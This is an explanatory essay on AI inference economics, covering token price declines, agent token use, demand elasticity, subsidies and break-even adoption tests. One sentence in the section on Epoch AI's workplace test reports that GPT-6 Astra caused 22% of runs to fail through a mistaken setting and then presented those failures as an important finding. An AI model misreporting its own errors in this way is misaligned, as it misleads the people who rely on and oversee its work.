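Efficiency gains probably explain part of the July cut. Besides the 20% saving from rewritten low-level code, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that better speculative decoding raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. If the two gains are separate and both apply in full, the cost falls by about 30%. For an 80% fall, the remaining cost would have to drop by a further factor of about 3.5. OpenAI also describes large savings from distributing work better among its chips, but doesn't quantify them.

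Efficiency alone does not easily explain which prices OpenAI cut. OpenAI reported using GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable GPT-5.6 model, to improve Sol's draft model for speculative decoding, but it left Sol's price unchanged on July 30. It made the deepest cut to Luna, which faced the cheapest competitors.

The most important of these was DeepSeek. In April, it had released V4 Flash, an open-weight model priced at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Luna's launch price was seven times as high for input and 21 times as high for output. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro cost $0.435 and $0.87. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have compared poorly with V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Willison observed that after the cut, Luna cost less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

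Few American businesses seem to have moved to DeepSeek. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of companies on the corporate spending platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. But OpenAI may have cut its price to keep customers from leaving, in which case we would expect a low figure.

OpenAI probably accepted a thinner margin as well. Zhang and colleagues use a median observed gross margin of 73%, which means that tokens sold for $1 cost 27 cents to serve. If Luna started with that margin and its costs stayed the same, an 80% price cut would have meant selling those tokens for 20 cents, less than they cost to serve. A 30% saving would lower the cost to about 19 cents, just under the new price. Nobody outside OpenAI knows Luna's real margin, but modest savings and a much thinner margin could together have produced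 the cut without a loss on each token.

OpenAI has a reason to accept thin margins for a time. In a post the day after the cut, it argued that wider adoption supports more investment, which then improves intelligence and efficiency.

### Falling token prices and rising chip rents

Ramp calculates an effective price by dividing what American businesses spend on tokens by the number they use. Unlike list prices, it reflects which models customers choose and how much of their input is cached. Roytburg reports that it fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. From August 1, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22% to 90 cents.

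The decline continued into the autumn. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late October Ramp's index was 48% below its peak. Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by volume, had fallen 54%, from $2.07 in late May to under $1.

Both indices reflect changes in what customers buy, so neither measures the price of a fixed capability. On Ramp, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Caching can also lower the average price even when every list price stays the same. Suppose new input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs 20 cents. If the cached share rises from 80% to 90%, the average price of input falls from 56 cents to 38 cents, or by 32%. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it excludes savings from moving to open-weight models.

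Chip rents rose over the same months. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that the industry's costs already exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing. The two trends alone don't show this, because chips are rented by the hour and customers pay by the token. If a chip's rent rises from $3 to $4 an hour while its output doubles from 10 million to 20 million tokens an hour, the cost per million tokens falls from 30 cents to 20 cents.

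Output per chip has been rising. Given the gains in capacity for agent work that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for the past year, the rent for a unit of computing could rise by 77% before the chip cost of an agent's tokens went up. Cheaper tokens may also help push rents up. Customers use more tokens when the price falls, and if usage grows faster than output per chip, providers need more chips and bid against one another for them.

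Higher chip rents can still reduce a provider's margin if competition pushes the token price down faster than output per chip rises. Margins shrink sooner for companies that rent chips at current prices than for those that own their chips or signed long contracts before rents rose.

### Whether investors subsidise the price

AI companies have raised large sums from investors, and some lose money, so prices may be falling because investors cover part of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader, raised this objection to the 13-fold rate in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary. Lehr suggested adding the companies' losses to the price and expected the decline to then look much flatter.

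Whether prices are below cost depends on which costs they should cover. If the observed gross margins are right, customers pay well over the cost of serving their tokens. The prices charged by open-weight hosts are a second check, because these companies don't pay for model development and can't easily sell below cost for long. The price of a given capability has fallen quickly on open-weight models too. This evidence isn't conclusive. Roytburg notes that Chinese companies are fighting their own price war, and a host with wealthy backers can also sell at a loss for a while.

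The case that there is a subsidy is stronger when the cost of developing models is included. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2025 finances of two developers of closed models, one of them OpenAI. After paying for inference, neither had enough revenue left to cover the value its models had lost during the year. This result changes if OpenAI's spending on non-paying users is excluded, and it also depends on how quickly models lose value. At the depreciation rates that official statisticians use for software, both companies show a surplus.

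A model that loses its customers within months has little time to earn back its development cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a 60% margin, a frontier version covers that cost only if its annualised revenue a month after launch is about 2.6 to 3.1 times as large. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need to be selling at a rate of roughly $3 billion a year by then. Developers can recover some of any shortfall later, because each model's data and methods help them build the next, but the work needs financing until then.

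A constant subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them fall faster. If investors cover half the cost every year, the price is always half of what it would otherwise be, so it falls at the same rate as the cost. For subsidies to explain a 13-fold price drop in one year without better technology, investors would have to go from covering none of the cost to covering 92% of it.

If that half-price subsidy ended, prices would double once. They would return to their earlier level after halving, which takes a little over three months at the 13-fold rate and about 16 months at Zhu's. Some customers already saw small increases of this kind when Google and DeepSeek ended their promotional prices.

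An end to investment in new models would affect prices for longer. Hosts could keep selling existing open-weight models for the cost of running them, which would limit what anyone could charge for the same capability. But most savings have reached buyers through new models, so fewer new models would mean that prices fall more slowly. Developers would also have to recover more of their training costs from the first customers for each new capability, who would pay more.

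## Why bills rise while prices fall

What a buyer spends on AI is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a firm pays $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens on each task and runs 1,000 tasks a month. Each task costs 20 cents, and the monthly bill is $200. A year later the price has fallen fivefold, to $2, but the firm has moved to a model that uses ten times as many tokens per task. Each task now costs 40 cents. If the firm has also found enough new uses for the model to run three times as many tasks, its monthly bill rises to $1,200.

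### Why new capabilities use more tokens

Reasoning accounts for part of the increase. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the list prices of eight reasoning models with the bills for running them on nine sets of tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks on it cost 22% more, $643 against $527. It generated about six times as many reasoning tokens. On one competition mathematics problem, both models found the right answer, GPT-5.2 with 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash with 11,749. The model with the lower list price cost more in 22% of the paper's comparisons, and in 32% in a revised version that covers 12 sets of tasks.

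A single model's cost also depends on its reasoning setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting. The average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the top setting, even though extra effort couldn't improve the success rate on these tasks. Input tokens made up 43 cents of that increase, because the model made about 28 calls per task instead of 15 and reread the task history at each call. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

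Long tasks are disproportionately expensive for agents because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. An agent that finishes in 10 steps reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 110,000. An agent that needs 30 steps reads 930,000, more than eight times as many. Caching makes most of these tokens cheaper but doesn't reduce their number.

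Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use on 500 real software bugs, with eight models and four runs per bug. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model whose costs they broke down in detail, cached input was the largest expense at every stage, despite its steep discount.

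Agents also use tokens when they are stuck. In the more expensive runs, they more often reopened and re-edited the same files. The most expensive of the four runs on a bug typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but success rates levelled off at costs well below the highest. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per bug on the 100 bugs that no model fixed than on the 230 that every model fixed. Buyers can't easily budget for this, because the models' forecasts of their own token use were usually too low and only loosely related to the real figures.

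Running several attempts in parallel multiplies the cost again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a test can identify a correct result, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time, at five times the cost. Five more attempts raise the chance only to 97%.

### What tasks cost in recent tests

ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles in which a model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Its organiser, ARC Prize, publishes costs alongside scores. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The newsletter *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost at roughly $4,500 per task. The 2025 results for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

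| Model | Test | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 | about $5,100 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 68% | about $1 | about $1.50 |
| GPT-5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | $0.51 | $0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 | $12.86 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% | $2 to $4 | $12.50 to $25 |
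| GPT-5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort, 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, tasks solved at every setting | 100% by selection | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, top effort, 2026 | the same tasks | 100% by selection | $1.24 | $1.24 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate, since the buyer also pays for failures. A GPT-5 attempt cost only 43% more on the harder ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but each solved puzzle cost more than nine times as much. The cost per solved puzzle is even higher for a buyer who has to pay someone to check the answers.

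More spending doesn't guarantee more success. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. They ran each task only once per setting, so chance could explain the drop. Starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the top setting, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. But this approach requires a reliable check, which many kinds of work lack.

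### Ord's case that long tasks may cost too much

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people who could do the same work. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially. If tasks at the time horizon become three times as long each year and cost three times as much, AI stays equally competitive with human labour. If their cost grows faster than their length, AI becomes less competitive on the longest tasks it can do.

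Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate an hourly cost for each model, dividing the spending by the length of the task in human hours. Each model has a "sweet spot" where this cost is lowest. Beyond it, extra spending buys less and less, until the model reaches what Ord calls its saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where their hourly cost is lowest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost roughly 25 times as much, $240 instead of $10. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its time horizon, and would still fail half of them. Ord saw moderate evidence that even hourly costs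 were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind the headline time horizons.

The absolute figures are weak, as Ord acknowledged. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, and the chart covered only a few models. It also plotted a limit on spending per task instead of average spending. The limit must cover the most expensive tasks that count towards the time horizon, so dividing it by the horizon overstates the cost of a typical success.

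A bill can also rise because the task is larger, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. If an agent costs 5% as much as a person on both a one-hour task and an eight-hour task, the longer task costs eight times as much but saves the same proportion. Ord's concern applies if the agent's cost rises as a share of the person's, say from 5% to 80%. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, but it illustrated this with invented data.

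Later evidence supports Ord's view that agents reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. METR (2026) had agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents made cheaper progress at first, then slowed down. METR estimated that people became better value than agents once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved little.

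### Denain's reply that the burden is temporary

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote a reply to Ord for Epoch AI. It mainly addressed a related essay, in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making longer outputs useful. Denain agreed that a new capability can be expensive to use at first, but argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as models need fewer tokens and each token becomes cheaper. Ord's cost analysis couldn't show this decline because it only included models that were among the best when they came out.

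Denain gave the example of the first AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if the cost fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year.

Ord and Denain measure different things. Ord tracks the cost of the best performance available, while Denain tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, which can fall even as the best performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. In a note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) similarly distinguishes the score a model reaches at high spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score.

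The ARC-AGI-1 results can be used to test Denain's claim on one capability. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview scored about 88% at a cost of $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for $11.64 per task. That is a 387-fold fall, far faster than Denain's estimate. However, the starting point exaggerates the fall, because the o3 preview was a demonstration and OpenAI spent heavily to gain the last few points. A version that scored 75.7% stayed within the contest's $10,000 limit for the whole test.

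In Denain's own example, the cost fell more slowly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

Both cases support Denain on the direction but leave the length of the wait very uncertain. Denain also expected some limits, since very small models may never become capable agents and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Zhu's index of the price per task is inconclusive, so it doesn't show how well the benchmark trend applies to ordinary work. Ord's argument remains strongest for buyers who always want the longest task that AI can do, because they pay the launch price of each new model.

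### How demand responds to lower prices

The number of tasks also changes with the price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Usage after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
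|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 29% lower |
| 1 | twice as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% higher |

Total spending rises when the elasticity is above 1. This is often called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and saw limited scope for a Jevons effect. The estimates come from price differences between companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts without adding to total usage, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price,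 although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token consumption rose. Over several years the response could be larger, because companies need time to build products around cheaper models.

Spending was still growing early in 2026. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), American firms reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*.

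Phillips reports that spending on tokens was then flat in August and September among the businesses that use Ramp, even though token use kept rising, because the market price indices fell. If the average price falls by 20% and spending stays the same, usage has risen by 25%. An elasticity of about 1 would produce flat spending like this, but two months of data can't establish it. Companies were also deliberately cutting costs. Roytburg reports that many had begun to steer employees away from frontier models by default, and that the heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

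### Growth from lower prices and growth from better models

Usage may rise after a price cut because the same model costs less, or because a new model can do work that the old one couldn't, so the rise alone doesn't show that the cut caused it. Suppose usage triples in a year in which the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the lower price doubles usage, and better models and other causes account for the remaining 1.5-fold increase. If the elasticity is 0.5, the lower price raises usage only 1.4-fold, and the other causes account for a 2.1-fold increase.

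Lower prices probably explain only a small part of the growth in OpenRouter's traffic. Weekly traffic rose about 13,700-fold between February 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, prices at constant quality fell about 27-fold, based on the 71% annual decline that Zhang and colleagues estimated. If the elasticity of demand were 1, that fall would have increased traffic only 27-fold. The rest of the growth came from other sources, such as better models, new customers and agents that reread long histories.

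Buyers have also used lower prices to move to stronger models. In a 2026 article quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, three of the economists who estimated the elasticities track the capability of the models people use, weighted by tokens. The median capability score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

### Who can run a new capability at scale

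When a capability is new and needs many tokens, a large budget matters more than access to the model. If the cost falls at a steady rate, the wait until a buyer can afford it is:

years = ln(starting cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

If the cost of a $50,000 task falls tenfold a year, a buyer who can pay $5,000 waits one year and a buyer who can pay $500 waits two. If it falls fivefold a year, the first buyer waits about a year and a half and the second almost three years.

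Spending on AI is already very uneven. According to Roytburg, the top 1% of firms on Ramp spend about $7,200 per employee each month and account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Their annual spending is about $86,400 per employee, roughly 42 times the average in the Atlanta Fed survey, though the two sources define AI spending differently.

The supply of chips can also restrict use. A data centre that can serve a trillion tokens a day can complete a million tasks a day if each takes a million tokens, but only 10,000 if each takes 100 million. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that if models need heavy computation at every use, developers may be able to run fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level system may cost more.

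At o3's December 2024 cost, a university group with $10,000 could have run two ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while a company with $10 million could have run more than 2,200. A year later, the same $10,000 would have paid for about 860 puzzles, at a slightly higher success rate.

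## When a capability is cheap enough to adopt

A buyer who can afford a new capability still needs a reason to use it. For most businesses, the reason is that AI would cost less than the way they do the task now. The model's bill is only part of that comparison. AI is worth adopting when:

set-up cost per task + running cost + checking cost + expected cost of errors < cost of the existing method

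The set-up cost per task is the cost of connecting the model to a company's data and software, testing it and training staff, divided by the number of tasks it will do. The running cost is the price of using the model for one task. The checking cost is mostly the cost of paying someone to review the output. The expected cost of errors is the chance that a mistake gets past the check, multiplied by the cost of the damage it does.

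Suppose the existing method costs $10 per task, and a company is considering a model that costs $5 per task. Set-up costs $20,000, which adds $2 per task over the 10,000 tasks the company expects to run. Checking each task takes $3 of somebody's time. One task in 50 contains a missed mistake that costs $100 to fix, which adds an average of $2 per task. The total is $12 per task, $2 more than the existing method.

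| Running cost | Other costs | Total with AI | Existing method | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $7 | $12.00 | $10 | existing method |
| $0.50 | $7 | $7.50 | $10 | AI |
| $0.05 | $7 | $7.05 | $10 | AI |

A tenfold fall in the running cost saves $4.50 per task and changes the decision. Another tenfold fall saves only 45 cents, and the task would still cost $7 even if the model were free.

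AI breaks even when the running cost falls to $3 ($10 minus the other $7), so the company doesn't need the full first tenfold fall. Falling from $5 to $3 takes about ten weeks at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, and a year at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. For this task, the large disagreement over how fast prices fall changes the adoption date by less than ten months.

The test applies only when AI would replace a method already in use. Some tasks have no existing method to replace, such as the reading of 10,000 papers that CatalystNeuro plans to give a model. For these tasks, the buyer compares the cost with the value of the result.

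### Which tasks respond to cheaper inference

Cheaper inference matters most for tasks in which the running cost is a large part of the total. The figures for these three tasks are invented:

| Task | Existing method | Set-up, checking and errors | Running cost | Total now | Total after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software bug that has automated tests | $100 | $25 | $120 | $145 | $37 |
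| Reviewing a contract for a large purchase | $300 | $330 | $5 | $335 | $330.50 |
| Sorting a customer's email | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.11 | $0.101 |

The bug fix becomes worth automating when the price falls. Sorting email was already worth automating, so the lower price just saves the company a little money. The lawyer keeps doing the contract review however cheap the model gets, because checking the model's work would mean reading most of the document anyway, and a missed clause could be expensive. A more reliable model might change that, even if it cost ten times as much to run.

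Robots are an extreme case of a capability held back by price. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, although mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

Buyers of AI for office work often choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Buyers can identify these tasks by testing models on their own work. The head of evaluations at the media company Every (2026) built a personal benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work.

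### The bakery and the 23% estimate

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, across American businesses. Earlier studies had counted the tasks that AI might be able to do, a measure economists call exposure. This study also examined whether a firm would save money by automating those tasks.

The researchers searched O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and found 414 tasks outside farming that workers do by looking, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy and running it for five years, and compared that cost with five years' pay for the workers' time on the task.

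The study's example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. That time costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. The study puts the engineering cost of a vision system that could do the checking at $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the bakers' time is worth about $65,000, while engineering and maintenance cost about $2.9 million. Even if data and computing were free, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the savings on salaries to cover that cost.

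Inference would be a tiny part of the system's cost to the bakery. The study assumes that the system needs no more hours of chip time than the workers spend on the task, at 34 cents an hour and 85% utilisation, which comes to about $240 a year for the bakery. The system wouldn't have been worth building even if inference were free.

Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Firms would have saved money by automating 23% of the vision work, measured by pay. Changing one cost assumption at a time, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, raised that share to 33% at most. With free data, free computing and a much smaller engineering team, it rose to 49%.

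Scale made a bigger difference. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, AI would be cheaper for 88% of the work. Acting alone, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the cost estimates were rough even at the time. The researchers took the engineering cost from a single project, which predicted time series rather than interpreting images, and applied it to every task. About 40% of the tasks also required accuracy above 95%, which was outside the range of the data used to build the cost formula.

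The general pattern in the study's results is likely to hold for longer than the specific figures. Automating some vision tasks would save a firm millions of dollars, while automating others would save less than $1,000, so raising the share of tasks worth automating by a given amount required a much larger proportional cut in cost. In the study's simulation, if system costs had halved every year from 2022, half of the vision work would have been worth automating by 2026.

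### Customisation and general models

*The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by members of the same team, describes the cost of adapting a general model to each firm's needs as the "last mile" of AI. If computing gets cheaper faster than data or skilled staff, the costs of data and staff will come to determine what is worth automating, as they already did for the bakery.

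A specialist company can spread the cost by selling one system to many firms, an arrangement known as AI-as-a-service. But the firms have to agree to buy it, and they may have to share private data. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted a model to identify broken parts from customers' photographs. An outside company was unlikely to have enough pictures of that manufacturer's parts to train one.

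High accuracy adds to the cost of adapting a model. In the formula Svanberg and colleagues used, halving a vision system's error rate takes about 320 times as much training data. A firm can avoid much of that cost by using a less accurate system and keeping people to handle the cases it can't.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for the same 420 vision tasks from which the earlier study drew its 414. Using a survey of 3,778 experts on these tasks, it estimates that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the work, measured by pay, mostly by automating part of a task. This doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024, because the two studies model the decision differently.

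General language models need less customisation. A firm can often describe a task in ordinary words and get a usable result the same day, which avoids most of the data collection and training described in the vision study. Svanberg and colleagues expected language to transfer between settings better than images do, and noted that companies already have a lot of text. They still expected that firms would need to tune models for specialised knowledge, such as the details of their own products.

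*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) shows the breadth of these language models by testing them on examples drawn from more than 10,000 O*NET tasks that involve text. People with experience of the work judge whether each output is at least minimally acceptable without human help. In preliminary results, the success rate depended only weakly on how long the task would take a person. Under the older approach, a firm might have had to build a separate system for each task.

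A low set-up cost doesn't make a model worth using if using it takes as long as doing the work without it. For example, a baker can now photograph a tray of berries and ask a general model whether they have spoiled, but looking at the berries is quicker.

### Which capabilities spread early

The break-even test suggests that adoption should come first for tasks done in high volume, because the set-up cost is spread over more of them. In the first example, a company with 1,000 tasks instead of 10,000 would pay $20 of set-up for each, and AI would not break even, even with free inference. Adoption should also come early for tasks that need little integration with other systems, since they cost less to set up, and for tasks where checking is cheap or mistakes do little harm. It should also come early where models reached the necessary level long ago and the price of that level has since fallen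 a long way.

Programming has most of these features. Code is already digital, programmers produce a lot of it, and automated tests can catch many mistakes for almost nothing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

Programmers in Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data switch quickly to new models despite their high prices, probably because the alternative, an engineer's time, is expensive too. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a $20 run that saves half an hour is worth paying for. A capability can therefore spread while it is still new if it replaces costly work.

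Translation fits the price expectation better. Frontier models keep their share of OpenRouter's translation traffic much longer, which suggests that the models people already had were good enough. This evidence is indirect, because it measures how often users change models, not how much translation work has moved to AI. Mistakes also matter more in some translations than in others. A clumsy sentence in a hotel review does little harm, while a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet could be fatal. Only someone who reads both languages can properly check either translation.

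Customer service has a high volume of conversations, but a poor answer can lose a customer, and the company may never find out why. In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The following year, its chief executive said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna may not be typical of the industry, but its case shows how a business can count the savings on each conversation before it sees the cost of errors.

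According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, biology researchers now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They use language models for literature reviews, writing and coding, among other things. These tasks don't require connecting the model to laboratory equipment, and a biologist can check much of the output by reading it. Acknowledgements are evidence of how many researchers use a tool, but weak evidence of how much of their work they use it for.

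### When quality matters more than price

A model with a low price is still expensive to use if it does a task badly, because somebody has to find and fix its mistakes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got about the same information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

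The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

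Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index. So a top score on that index didn't mean a model could do this work without correction.

Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours at $60 an hour. A model can draft it for $20, but the employee then spends nine hours checking and correcting the draft, so the total is $560 instead of $600. Free inference would reduce that total by $20, while a better draft that needed only six hours of checking and correction would reduce it by $180.

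Adoption can come quickly once a model is good enough. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This evidence comes from one small organisation with exacting standards, and other employers may accept work that Epoch AI would reject.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and animations. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best agent's success rate at 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts it at 16.1% and values the 240 projects at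 $144,000, an average of $600 each.

A client who tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails avoids an average of $15 in freelance fees per project at a 2.5% success rate, and about $95 at 15.8%. That is the most the client could spend on running and checking each attempt without losing money. If checking costs $40, trying the agent first would have lost money at the old success rate even with free inference. At the new rate, it saves money as long as the attempt costs less than $55 to run.

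The real saving would be smaller if agents succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

### Whether organisations or agents set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They discuss the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases. AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation, and cheaper tokens don't shorten them. The researchers treat such obstacles as problems to work on, for instance by asking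 how regulators could test drugs faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. To avoid such a failure, a hospital has to run its own trial first, which takes time and adds to the set-up cost.

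Organisations also find it hard to capture small savings. If AI takes over a tenth of each employee's work, the company still has to pay for the change and may not be able to cut any jobs. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms therefore invest more readily when they can automate a whole job, which is easier when the job consists of only a few tasks. By this reasoning, two firms offered the same capability at the same price could make different decisions because they divide work into jobs differently.

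The opposing view is that AI itself will lower the cost of adopting AI. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies hold the strongest form of this view, that superintelligence will remove the obstacles to adoption. A more modest version requires only agents that are good at programming, since much of integration is connecting databases, writing tests and converting files, and agents already do this kind of work. Li and colleagues add that sharing a single agent among many firms spreads the development cost, which makes far more tasks worth automating.

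In the original example, set-up cost $2 per task. If $1.60 of that pays for programming and agents make programming ten times cheaper, set-up falls to 56 cents. This saves $1.44, more than three times what the company saves from the second tenfold fall in the running cost. The 40 cents not spent on programming might pay for staff training and a security review, which agents can help with but can't approve.

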